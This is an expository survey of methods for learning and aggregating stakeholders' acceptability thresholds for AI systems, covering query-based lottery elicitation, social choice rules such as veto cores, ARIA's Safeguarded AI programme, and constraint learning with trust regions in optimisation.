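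The randomised algorithm learns at most about 2,700 boundaries on average instead of 10,000, but the upper bound on its total number of questions is higher than the number needed to learn every boundary. This is because the bound covers up to about 43 rounds, and the algorithm asks all 10,000 stakeholders a question in each round. Roughly, the bound on these checks alone exceeds the number of questions in full elicitation whenever n is larger than 1/ε. The theorem therefore guarantees fewer boundary searches, which is useful if those are the most demanding part, but not fewer questions overall. A real run may stop well before 43 rounds.

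Every method has to ask every stakeholder. A method that returns a lottery without consulting someone could be wrong, because that person might reject every lottery. Asking everyone accounts for nearly all of the 10,010 queries. The rest come from a case in which three stakeholders each demand a minimum share of a different option and the minimum shares add up to 100%, so only one lottery satisfies them. At steps of 1%, there are 4,851 possibilities. A yes or no at best halves the number remaining, so finding the right one takes at least 13 answers. Even one stakeholder may have to answer m questions, because that person might accept a single option and no mixture. Asking everyone is realistic for a dozen review teams but hardly for a million users.

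### What the proofs require of the answers

All these results assume that nobody gives a wrong answer. In the search between options 3 and 2, one mistaken yes to a 25% share of option 2 would make the developer record a turning point of 1/4 instead of 2/5. With option 1 favoured, the loop would then return (0.3125, 0.5625, 0.125). Stakeholder 2's utility for this lottery is 0.6875, below the threshold of 0.7, so the result is a false acceptance. The loop wouldn't reveal the error, because it never queries people again once it has learned their boundaries. Showing the final lottery to everybody would catch the error and take at most n more queries. A mistaken no makes the boundary too strict and could rule out every lottery even when an acceptable one exists.

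Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, describe a repair for random errors in this kind of search. The developer asks each question r times and takes the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the search needs at most Q answers, then

r = 2 log(Q/δ)/(1 − 2p)², rounded up and with the natural logarithm,

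keeps the chance of any wrong majority below δ. The adaptive loop with three stakeholders needs at most 63 answers. If one answer in ten is wrong and δ is 0.05, each question needs 23 repetitions, for a total of up to 1,449 answers.

Even if people don't just repeat a remembered answer, the error rate will probably rise above 10%, because a binary search moves towards the mixtures about which the stakeholder is most undecided. At an error rate of 45%, r rises to 1,428. Stopping each search early and staying some distance inside the boundary would take fewer questions. But the scale of a stakeholder's utilities can't be inferred from yes-or-no answers, so the same distance may be a large margin for one stakeholder and a trivial one for another.

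The step ε is also necessary, because one stakeholder may require a share of at least t for an option while another requires at most t. Only a share of exactly t then satisfies both, and no finite number of answers can identify an arbitrary real number. If the true utilities and thresholds are not multiples of ε, and stakeholders answer according to rounded values, the final lottery may fall short of a true threshold by up to 2ε. At a step of 0.1, stakeholder 3 could end up with 0.1 instead of the required 0.3. A finer step adds few questions, but people must notice smaller differences to answer them.

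#### Judging mixtures

The eighth question in the search above asks stakeholder 2 to judge a mixture with 40.2% of option 2, after rejecting one with 39.8%. Few people could make this judgement by introspection, but an organisation with a measurable standard can calculate the answer. For example, a safety team that permits harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky prompts can test each version of a chatbot and calculate the rate for any mixture. Teh and Goldberg point out that the linear model is exact for such average rates. They also explain that it allows for aversion to risk in the outcomes themselves, because the utilities can reflect it. The model does not cover people who object to variability itself or who give small probabilities extra weight.

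A hospital might accept either of two versions of a system but reject any mixture of them, because its staff want to know how the system will behave. If the hospital rejected a mixture, the boundary procedure would then check each version separately, find both accepted and return the result that the hospital accepts everything, which contradicts the earlier rejection. The proofs assume this contradiction can't happen, but in practice it would be a useful warning that the model doesn't fit.

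Choo and colleagues also do not address the possibility that stakeholders answer strategically. In the run that favoured option 1, honest answers gave option 3 a share of 12.5% and stakeholder 3 a utility of 0.30. By answering as if option 3 needed a share of at least 2/9, stakeholder 3 could have raised that share to 22% and their own utility to 0.378, and the other two would still have accepted the lottery. Exaggerating is risky, because a demand for 25% would have left no acceptable lottery, but a stakeholder who knows the others' limits can avoid demanding too much. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* leaves a study of real stakeholders, whose answers may be uncertain or strategic, to future work.

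### When no lottery is acceptable

If no lottery satisfies all the learned boundaries, the developer can extract a certificate without further queries. A certificate is a group of at most m stakeholders whose requirements cannot all be met. The limit of m comes from Helly's theorem, a result in geometry about when convex sets share a point. A certificate may consist of a single stakeholder who rejects every option.

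Teh and Goldberg give an example with two versions of a chatbot.

| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient | 1% | 2% |

A safety team allows harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky prompts, and a hospital allows at most 9% of harmless requests to be refused. Sending two thirds of conversations to the strict version satisfies both. A regulator then limits harmful replies to 0.3% of risky prompts. Complying requires sending at least 87.5% of conversations to the strict version, but the hospital's limit allows at most 70%. The certificate consists of the regulator and the hospital. The safety team isn't part of the conflict, so persuading it to relax its limit wouldn't help.

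Choo and colleagues advise a developer in this position to change the available options, for instance by adding mitigations or a safer mode of operation, instead of searching longer. The certificate helps set the target for that change. Here, reducing the strict version's refusals from 12% to 10% would be enough, because a mixture with 87.5% weight on the improved version would exactly meet both the regulator's and the hospital's limits. With more stakeholders, removing one conflict may expose another. The developer should also confirm the boundaries of the stakeholders named in the certificate before redesigning, because a single mistaken answer can make a conflict appear where none exists.

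A redesign takes time, and the certificate doesn't determine what to run in the meantime. Teh and Goldberg treat keeping the current system as one of the options rather than a neutral default. If every stakeholder asked only for something at least as good as the current system, keeping it would satisfy them all and there could be no correct certificate. A correct certificate for a menu that includes the current system therefore means that at least one stakeholder finds the current system unacceptable, and the developer has to choose whose requirement to leave unmet.

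## Setting one constraint when stakeholders disagree

Stakeholders cannot all agree on an option when two of their limits conflict, as the regulator's and the hospital's do in the chatbot example, or when one stakeholder rejects every option. Acting anyway requires a rule that turns the conflicting thresholds into one constraint.

### Five thresholds and five rules

Suppose a town wants to set the highest speed limit that residents will accept for self-driving delivery vans on one street. Five residents state the highest limit they would tolerate: a parent 10 km/h, a cyclist 20, a shopkeeper 25, a commuter 30 and a courier 40.

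Under unanimity, the town picks the fastest limit that all five accept. Under a quota, it picks the fastest limit that a fixed share accept, here four out of five. It can also set the limit at the median of the five thresholds.

Thresholds alone are not enough to apply a worst-off rule or a bargaining rule, because both depend on how much each resident gains. Suppose that, compared with having no vans, a limit of s gives a resident with threshold τ a gain of s(τ − s). Each resident's gain is then zero at their threshold and largest at half of it. The worst-off rule maximises the smallest of the five gains, while the Nash bargaining solution, a standard bargaining rule from game theory, maximises their product.

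| Rule | Limit (km/h) | Residents who find it unacceptable | Limit if the parent accepts no vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 10 | None | No vans |
| Quota of four in five | 20 | Parent | 20 |
| Median threshold | 25 | Parent and cyclist | 25 |
| Worst-off | 5 | None | No vans |
| Nash bargaining | 7.7 | None | No vans |

The limit varies by a factor of five across the rows, although the residents' views are the same in each. Unanimity, the worst-off rule and bargaining protect the parent, but they also let the parent keep the vans out altogether. The quota and the median prevent this by ignoring the parent's objection, however strong it is. A quota of three in five would give the same limit as the median.

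The results for the worst-off rule and bargaining depend on the assumed gains. The worst-off rule also requires measuring residents' gains on a common scale, since the town has to decide whose gain is smallest. Bargaining doesn't need a common scale, because doubling one resident's gains doubles every product and leaves the best limit unchanged.

### Satisfying as many people as possible

A town that wants to satisfy as many residents as possible can try each threshold they state, because speeds lie on a single scale. Lotteries over many options don't, and Choo and colleagues state that finding the lottery that the most stakeholders accept is NP-hard, even if the developer already knows all their utilities and thresholds. No known method always solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

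Deciding whom to leave out is the hard part. For any given group, a linear programme quickly finds a lottery that everyone in it accepts or shows that there is none. Unanimity requires checking only one group, but if stakeholders can be left out, 30 of them form more than a billion possible groups. The problem stays manageable if there are few options. With three options, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and each stakeholder's boundary is a line across it. At least one of the best lotteries lies where two boundaries cross, where a boundary meets an edge of the triangle, or at a corner. For 10,000 stakeholders, that leaves about 50 million points to check.

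### Collective consent

Counting acceptances doesn't distinguish a united minority from scattered objectors. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for rules that do in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* In their model, each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold, and approves the options whose utility reaches the threshold. A rule then returns the set of options to which society consents. The set can be any size, including empty, and a later decision picks one option from it, so an optimiser can use it as a feasible set.

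Dong and colleagues develop a rule for each of three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a decisively better option exists.

An approval threshold admits every option that at least a share α of people approve. Dong and colleagues prove that approval thresholds are the only rules that treat people alike, treat equivalent options alike, never exclude an option because it gained an approval, and evaluate each option independently of the others.

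The disapproval veto core protects minorities. A group of s people out of n can block an option if every member rejects it and prefers more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. A tenth of the population can therefore block roughly the worst tenth of the options, provided its members agree on which those are. The rule is based on work by the economist Hervé Moulin, who showed that no rule can guarantee groups more than this proportional veto without sometimes excluding every option.

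The disapproval Smith set is based on comparing options in pairs. A person counts in favour of c over d if they approve c and reject d, or if they reject both and prefer c. The set contains every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins or ties. If there are options that everybody approves, the set consists of exactly those.

None of the three rules meets all three aims, so Dong and colleagues propose another rule, the approval-weighted veto core. It changes the blocking condition to a share of more than 1 − s/a, where a is the number of people who approve the option. Small groups keep roughly proportional power, and no option passes unless at least half the population approves it. Taking the Smith set of the options that survive this rule meets all three aims.

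Suppose the town must choose among ten limits, from 5 to 50 km/h in steps of 5, and the residents rank them by the gains above.

| Rule | Limits allowed (km/h) | If the parent rejects every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
| Disapproval veto core | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then Smith set | 5 and 10 | 5 |

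The parent and the cyclist both reject 25 km/h and prefer the four lower limits, which are 40% of the menu. To block 25 km/h under the disapproval veto core, they would need to prefer more than 60% of the menu to it. Under the approval-weighted version they need only a third, because three people approve 25 km/h and 1 − 2/3 is a third. The last row shows how much the Smith set can amplify one objection. If the parent rejects everything, the parent's choice of 5 km/h prevails, because the other four people approve every limit from 5 to 20 km/h and so their preferences among these limits don't count.

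Veto cores also depend on the menu. If the town added ten limits that nobody wants, from 55 to 100 km/h, the four lower limits would be only 20% of the menu, so the parent and the cyclist could no longer block 25 km/h under the approval-weighted rule. Whoever writes the menu can therefore weaken a minority's veto without changing anyone's opinion. Approval thresholds avoid this problem, but they give a small minority either no power or, if α is close to 100%, a veto over everything.

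Dong and colleagues also prove that any rule meeting four conditions excludes at least everything that the disapproval veto core excludes. First, it must be possible to identify the group responsible for each exclusion. Second, a minority facing a majority with exactly opposite preferences must be able to block its proportional share of bad options. Third, a group's power to block an option must depend only on its own members' answers. Fourth, the group must keep that power when a member comes to approve more of the other options or prefers more of them to the blocked one.

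The approval-weighted version gives groups more veto power than the proportional veto does, so by Moulin's result it must sometimes leave no options. For example, this happens when two equally large groups each reject everything the other approves.

#### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets with 1,048 elections, 600 of them synthetic. In the 319 elections from CoVal, a dataset published on an OpenAI research blog, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could mark answers as unacceptable. Another 60 are based on a survey of 301 people about who should receive a kidney. The rest come from nine political surveys and the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

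| Rule | Admits an option that fewer than half approve (CoVal / kidney) | Admits an option that a proportional veto would block (CoVal / kidney) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 / 0 | 50 / 37 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 / 60 | 0 / 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then Smith set | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The proofs guarantee the zeros for the last two rules, so the informative figures are the failures of the simpler rules. In 175 CoVal elections, at least one answer had everybody's approval. Majority approval also admitted a less widely approved answer in 150 of these elections, and the approval-weighted veto core did so in 132.

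CoVal is the most relevant dataset for AI limits because people marked the unacceptable answers themselves. The researchers dropped prompts for which nobody rejected an answer, so the failure rates apply only to contested prompts. In the kidney data, they counted a simulated recipient as approved by a person whenever that person's weights gave a positive score. The Moral Machine "voters" are statistical models of 137 countries, applied to randomly generated policies. Those results show how the rules perform on varied patterns of disagreement but provide little evidence of which limits people would set.

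### Choosing metrics as well as thresholds

The town already knew it wanted to limit speed, but for many AI systems, people also disagree about what to measure. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a job application filter that stakeholders might accept only if its bias is low enough. It proposes that stakeholders agree on metrics and binding thresholds before development starts, with a separate authorisation for each use.

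They suggest choosing a small set of metrics by multi-winner voting, which elects several candidates at once and can give sizeable groups fair representation. For the thresholds, they suggest medians, which limit the influence of outliers and strategic votes. They know of no earlier work on choosing metrics and thresholds together, ideally with fairness guarantees, and call it an open problem.

Voting on each metric's threshold separately can allow a system that every voter finds unacceptable. Suppose three people judge the job filter on its error rate, its bias by sex and its bias by age. Each person cares most about a different metric, allowing at most 2% on that one and 8% on the other two. The median threshold is then 8% for every metric. A system that scores 8% on all three meets every median but exceeds each person's 2% limit.

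Bachmann and colleagues note that even after stakeholders agree on a threshold, test results can leave it unclear whether a system has met it, so stakeholders may have to decide that collectively too.

### Gaining by misreporting a threshold

The average and median of the residents' thresholds are both 25 km/h. If the courier claimed to accept 100 km/h instead of 40, the average would rise to 37 but the median would stay at 25. The median is attractive mainly because it resists this kind of exaggeration.

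The median is fully proof against lying only if people report the limit they like best and become steadily less happy as the actual limit moves away from it in either direction. A threshold is instead the highest limit a person will tolerate. With the gains assumed above, the courier tolerates 40 km/h but likes 20 best, and can lower the median from 25 to 20 by reporting 20. If the town asked for favourite limits, the answers would be 5, 10, 12.5, 15 and 20. Nobody could gain by lying, but the median of 12.5 would be unacceptable to the parent.

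Under unanimity, the parent can gain by claiming a threshold of 5 instead of 10, which halves the limit and gives the parent their favourite. Under the four-in-five quota, the cyclist can do the same by claiming 10 instead of 20.

Dong and colleagues assume truthful answers and leave incentives to future work. In the street example, a stakeholder can manipulate their combined rule by lying. If everyone answers honestly, the rule allows only 5 and 10 km/h, the limits everyone approves. If the courier claims that only 20 km/h is acceptable, no limit has unanimous approval, so the rule allows 5, 10, 15 and 20. A town that picks the fastest allowed limit then chooses 20, the courier's favourite, even though the parent finds it unacceptable.

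### Whose judgement should count

Somebody sets the limits even if nobody asks the public. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a small number of decision-makers make most of the consequential choices in AI development. Engineers can estimate how often a van travelling at 25 km/h will injure somebody, but the town must still decide how many injuries to tolerate, and stakeholders may disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) argues that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, is well suited to handling such disagreements.

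One objection is that a majority can impose risks on the people most exposed to them. The median limit of 25 km/h suits the courier better than the parent, whose children may play in the street. A veto core gives only partial protection because it counts people rather than exposure. On her own, the parent can block only 50 km/h under the disapproval veto core.

Bachmann and colleagues question whether equal treatment is appropriate when a system affects some stakeholders more than others. If the parent's threshold counted three times, the median would fall from 25 to 20. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could choose the weight. But a majority that wants faster vans may also favour equal weights. A limit on injury risk that no vote can override would protect the parent more reliably, but it would take that decision away from the public.

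Respondents may also know too little to judge the risk. Bachmann and colleagues accept that many affected people lack expertise in machine learning. They recommend that people deliberate before stating their preferences, or that advocacy groups and regulators with technical knowledge represent them. Dong and colleagues also see deliberation as a complement to voting, and voting can settle any disagreement that remains after people deliberate.

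For the vans, experts could estimate the injuries at each speed and residents could judge how many are acceptable. This division of labour works less well for catastrophic risks from new AI models, where there is no comparable accident record and the public would have to judge estimates that even experts cannot check.

### The ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has supported work on these questions through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other systems against a formal safety specification. Such a specification has to state how much risk is acceptable, so ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of the problem. ARIA asked for ways to deliberate about acceptable risk thresholds, bargaining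 methods for irreconcilable differences, and tools for eliciting societal risk curves. These curves, common in nuclear safety and aviation, plot the acceptable frequency of accidents against the number of people killed.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams. One, led by Markus Brill, works on aggregating safety preferences for AI systems, and its grant supported Dong and colleagues' study of collective consent. Another, led by Aviv Ovadya, works on deliberative AI specifications.

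ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so fast that a dedicated machine-learning team had become much less valuable. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

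The programme still includes work on eliciting and aggregating preferences about acceptable risk, but the call for proposals has closed. ARIA planned to notify successful applicants in February 2025 and fund projects for up to 18 months, so projects that ran on schedule should be finished or nearly finished. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA expected to open a further £1 million call around late 2026 for evaluating its effects on society.

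### Who sets the limits in practice

Developers of the most capable AI models largely set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that leading companies use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how much harm people will accept.

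The law can leave this authority with developers rather than transfer it to the public. Stelling and colleagues describe a Californian act, SB-53, that requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework.

None of these studies and policy documents identifies a deployed AI system whose limits came from stakeholders instead of its developer. Such systems may still exist, because none of these sources was a systematic search for them, and a company could have agreed on limits privately with a customer such as a hospital.

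## Solving an optimisation problem that contains a learned constraint

Whoever sets the threshold, the designer still has to find the best behaviour that meets it. Checking every option works for a short list of car controllers, but not for a food ration that can combine 25 foods in any quantities. Operations research, which develops mathematical methods for planning and logistics, handles such cases with constraint learning. The designer fits a model ĥ(x) to data about past decisions, then has a solver

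maximise f(x) subject to ĥ(x) ≤ τ.

Training ends before the solver starts, so the model stays fixed while the solver varies x. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to build the model. If the model predicts a score, the designer can change the threshold τ later without refitting. If it learns from accept-or-reject labels, the labels already contain the threshold, and the designer chooses only the minimum probability of acceptance.

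### How a model becomes a set of constraints

A mixed-integer solver handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Usually, the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables. If the learned model ĥ is linear, it is already a weighted sum, so ĥ(x) ≤ τ can be added as a constraint unchanged.

A decision tree sorts behaviours by a series of yes-or-no questions and makes the same prediction for every behaviour that ends up in the same leaf. Suppose one leaf predicts that passengers accept a ride if the car stays at least 1.5 metres from cyclists and drives no faster than 50 km/h. These conditions are two linear constraints. If several leaves are acceptable, the solver can find the best behaviour in each and choose among them. If the problem contains other learned constraints too, the designer can add a 0-1 variable for each of these leaves, require exactly one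 variable to be 1, and apply only that leaf's conditions.

Neural networks can represent more complicated limits. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, recommend networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs v = max(0, u). Suppose u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. With a variable z that is either 0 or 1, four linear constraints reproduce the unit:

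v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v ≤ Uz, v ≤ u − L(1 − z).

If z is 1, the first and last constraints force v to equal u, which is possible only if u is not negative. If z is 0, the second and third force v to be 0, which is possible only if u is not positive.

For example, let u be a car's speed minus 30, for speeds from 0 to 50 km/h, so L is −30 and U is 20. At 42 km/h, z must be 1 and v must be 12. At 20 km/h, z and v must both be 0. If predicted discomfort is half of v and the limit is 4, the fastest acceptable speed is 38 km/h.

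Solvers usually begin by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, then split the problem into cases where it is 0 and cases where it is 1. Before the split, the constraints allow values of v that the unit would not output. At 30 km/h the unit should output 0, but with z at 0.6 the constraints allow any v up to 12. Needlessly wide bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 would allow v up to 500. Tight bounds save time because the solver can discard bad cases earlier.

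### The food-basket study

Maragno and colleagues tested constraint learning on a simplified planning problem for the World Food Programme, the United Nations agency for food aid, using Syria as the example. The solver chooses how many grams of each food a person receives per day and how to ship it. It minimises the cost of buying and transporting the food while meeting requirements for energy, protein and other nutrients. An earlier version of the optimisation model used rules that nutrition experts wrote to keep the food baskets palatable. In the new version, a learned model predicts palatability on a scale from 0 (inedible) to 1 (perfect), and the prediction must be at least 0.5.

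The researchers generated 121,589 baskets by computer and scored them with a formula based on suggestions from the agency's experts. No Syrians rated the baskets. The formula gives the highest score when the amount from each of five food groups is in the middle of a set range, such as 15 to 40 grams for oils and fats. One basket, mostly wheat with lentils but no meat, scored 0.436, which is too low to meet the limit. Another with chickpeas and some meat scored 0.741. Maragno and colleagues note that the procedure would be the same with survey data. However, a survey would yield far fewer ratings, and people would disagree with one another.

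The formula let the researchers check the true palatability of each solution. They solved the problem with 100 different sets of costs. The table gives the typical prediction error, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Model | Baskets held out from training | Baskets the solver chose | Chosen baskets, within a trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
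| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Gradient boosting's predictions were usually within 0.08 of the true value on held-out baskets, but their typical error on the baskets the solver chose was 0.50, enough to make an inedible basket appear to meet the limit.

The errors grew because optimisation favours extreme behaviours, which the data may not cover. Suppose one leaf of a tree contains every basket with more than 300 grams of wheat, and the training baskets in it had between 300 and 500 grams and an average palatability of 0.6. The tree also predicts 0.6 for a basket with 2 kilograms of wheat. If wheat is the cheapest way to meet the nutrient requirements, the solver is likely to choose that basket, and the fitted constraint does not prevent it.

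### Keeping the solver near the data

A trust region confines the solver to decisions close enough to the data for the model to be relied on. Maragno and colleagues use the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the observed decisions x₁ to x_N:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1.

Lindner and colleagues used the same construction to obtain a set of safe policies from safe demonstrations. Here the data include unpalatable baskets, so the hull only limits where the solver may use the model, and the learned constraint still has to exclude the unpalatable ones. With the hull in place, most models' errors fell to near their held-out level, but the decision tree's error was still twice its held-out level.

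The hull adds one λ for each data point, which slows the solver. With gradient boosting, the average time rose from half a second to a minute. One remedy is to start with a small sample of data points and add others only if they could improve the solution. Another is to divide the data into clusters and solve a separate problem within the hull of each. With 50 clusters, solving took 89% less time and the cost rose by less than 0.25% on average.

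Clusters also exclude gaps in the data. People might like baskets based on rice and baskets based on wheat but dislike a half portion of each. The hull of all the data includes such a mixture even if nobody has rated it. The food-basket study could not reveal this problem, because under its formula a mixture of two baskets is never less palatable than the worse of the two.

A hull can also enforce requirements that nobody wrote down. In a second study, Maragno and colleagues chose chemotherapy regimens using data from 495 groups of patients in past trials. Each drug has a variable that must be 1 if the regimen includes it and 0 otherwise. Averaging two different combinations gives a fraction for at least one variable, which isn't allowed, so the hull permits only combinations from past trials. This restriction keeps the regimens clinically reasonable but rules out every new combination, including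 any that would work better.

A designer who finds the hull too strict can allow solutions up to a distance ε outside it. In a simplified version of the food problem, costs fell as ε grew, and true palatability stayed around the limit of 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25. The designer of a real system couldn't find that value without asking people about baskets outside the hull.

#### Comparing trust regions

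An isolation forest is a trust region that follows the shape of the data more closely. Each of its trees splits the data at random values of random features. A point far from the others usually takes fewer splits to isolate than a point in a crowded area. The designer requires the solution to fall in a leaf deeper than a set number of splits in every tree. A solver can handle this requirement in the same way as other decision trees.

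In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) compared this method with other trust regions on seven standard test functions with two to ten variables. For each function, they generated ten datasets of 1,000 noisy points and fitted three models to each dataset, which gave 210 problems. In each problem, the solver minimised the model's prediction. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the result without a trust region and the true minimum, and by how much it reduced the model's error at the point the solver chose.

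| Trust region | Gap closed | Error reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine (a curved boundary around the data) | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Distance to the nearest data point | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for their spread | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Closeness to the main directions in which the data vary | 21.3% | 23.3% |

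The solver did better without a trust region than with the isolation forest in only 15 of the 210 problems. The isolation forest was also much faster than the support vector machine, which often used most of its one-hour limit.

However, a trust region can't make up for a poor prediction model. With random forests (averages of many decision trees) as the prediction model, the isolation forest's average result beat the best point already in the data on six of the seven functions. With linear regression, which had almost no predictive power on these functions, it beat that point on only one.

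The test also favours trust regions because Shi and colleagues centred each dataset on the true minimum, so any method that kept the solver close to the data also kept it close to the right answer. In a second set of tests, they removed the points nearest the minimum, but the remaining data still surrounded it. With an acceptability limit, the best behaviour is often at the edge of what people accept, where there may be less data. The models in this comparison also predicted the objective rather than a constraint. An error in the predicted objective reduces the benefit of the solution, whereas an error in a learned constraint can lead the solver to choose something unacceptable.

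### Paying for a safety margin

Within a trust region, the model can still be wrong by more than the distance to the threshold. A designer can allow for this by applying the limit to an upper confidence limit instead of the prediction:

ĥ(x) + k·s(x) ≤ τ.

Here s(x) is the standard error of the prediction, and a larger k gives a wider margin. The confidence intervals that ACOL uses to choose queries have the same form.

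Suppose the limit on harm is 4, the standard error is 0.5 everywhere, errors are normally distributed, and each unit of predicted harm brings 2 units of benefit. The optimal solution then has the largest predicted harm the constraint allows, which is 4 − 0.5k.

| k | Predicted harm | Benefit | Probability that true harm exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.50 | 7.0 | 16% |
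| 1.64 | 3.18 | 6.4 | 5% |
| 2.33 | 2.84 | 5.7 | 1% |

With no margin, the chosen behaviour is unacceptable half the time, even though the model is right on average. Reducing this risk from 50% to 5% lowers the benefit by 1.6 units.

These probabilities apply to a behaviour chosen independently of the model's errors, but a solver compares many behaviours. Suppose 20 attractive behaviours are all just over the limit and the model's errors on them are independent. With k at 1.64, each has an almost 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a k of about 2.8, which lowers the benefit to 5.2.

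For a linear model, the standard error grows with distance from the data, so the margin discourages extreme choices. But the calculation assumes that the true relationship is linear. In the food study, palatability falls when a basket has too much or too little of a food group, which a linear model cannot represent. The linear model's baskets cost 1,337 on average, more than those of any other single model, and their true palatability averaged 0.496, just below the limit.

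Maragno and colleagues say that allowing for uncertainty in models more complex than linear ones is an open problem. They instead get a safety margin by training several models on different random samples of the data and requiring most of them to predict that a basket meets the palatability limit. With one neural network, the baskets cost 1,307 on average and had a true palatability of 0.537. Requiring at least eight of ten networks to agree raised the cost by only 0.5%, to 1,313, and the palatability to 0.587. With 25 decision trees, requiring all of them to agree instead of half raised palatability by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%, and made violations rarer and smaller.

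Agreement among the models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Combining different kinds of model gives some protection, because a linear model and a neural network are less likely to be wrong in the same place. An ensemble of six models, each of a different kind, produced baskets that cost 1,313 and had a palatability of 0.57.

Margins also don't help with a harm that the constraint doesn't limit separately. In the chemotherapy study, 81% of patient groups were within the limit for blood toxicity under the treatments they actually received. This fell to 71% under regimens chosen with a single limit on the overall rate of severe side effects. With a separate limit for each side effect, the share was 82%, but average survival was about 0.4 months shorter. These figures are predictions from other models, since no patients received the chosen regimens.

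### Refitting the constraint during the search

A model that has to be accurate everywhere may need to be complicated, although the solver uses only a small part of it. In dynamic constraint learning, which Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) propose in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, the designer fits a new, simpler model at each stage of the search:

1. Start at a point among the data.
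2. Take the nearest data points and fit models of increasing complexity. Repeat this with more points until the error on held-out data stops falling, and keep the best model. If even that model is too inaccurate, stop.
3. Find the best decision that satisfies this local model within the convex hull of the points used to fit it. If none satisfies it, allow slack at a price.
4. Move to that decision and return to step 2, until the moves become very small or the number of rounds reaches a set maximum.

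The method assumes a fixed dataset and no further access to the true constraint. It refits the model to different parts of the same data but doesn't test the decisions it proposes. A designer who can still consult people could add that test. Öztekin and colleagues describe related methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, for cases where new trials are possible.

The researchers tested their method on a problem with a known constraint, using 100 noisy data points. The lowest objective value that satisfies the constraint is 0. A single polynomial fitted to all the data led the solver to a decision with a value of −11,614, which violates the constraint enormously. The single model seems to have had no trust region, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from local fitting. Of the 30 decisions that the dynamic method proposed, 16 came from local models with a relative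 test error below 0.15, the researchers' cutoff for reliability. Only six of those 16 satisfied the true constraint. The best of the six had a value of 0.05, but the decision from the model with the lowest test error violated the constraint. A designer who didn't know the true constraint could therefore easily have picked an unacceptable decision.

On a version of the food problem with 5,000 baskets, the optimisation chose the same basket with local decision trees as with a neural network fitted to all the data. The nutrient requirements or the shape of the data probably determined this choice, because two such different models would be unlikely to agree exactly if predicted palatability had determined it. The local trees gave the solver much smaller problems, with 642 to 1,242 variables instead of 5,091, though mainly because each local hull used fewer baskets.

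A third test was to find the cheapest concrete that reaches a required strength. The method proposed 50 mixtures in 43 seconds, while a solver using a random forest of 100 trees took 138 seconds to find one. All but one of the 50 were cheaper than the forest's mixture, but even the local models predicted that ten would fall short of the required strength. The other 40 were not checked by making the concrete. A forest of only ten trees was almost as accurate as the large one and took ten seconds, so a smaller global model may be the simpler remedy.

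The method comes with no proof that it converges or that its final decision is acceptable. In the experiments it kept moving back and forth near the learned boundary, so it rarely met the stopping rule. Öztekin and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty intervals to the local models, which would give their method a safety margin.

### How large a model can be

Designers no longer have to write the ReLU constraints by hand. Fang and Serra list several software packages, such as OMLT and Gurobi Machine Learning, that convert a trained network automatically. Network size is still the main obstacle. Each unit can be on or off, so N units have up to 2^N combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. In the worst case, a solver has to examine a large share of them.

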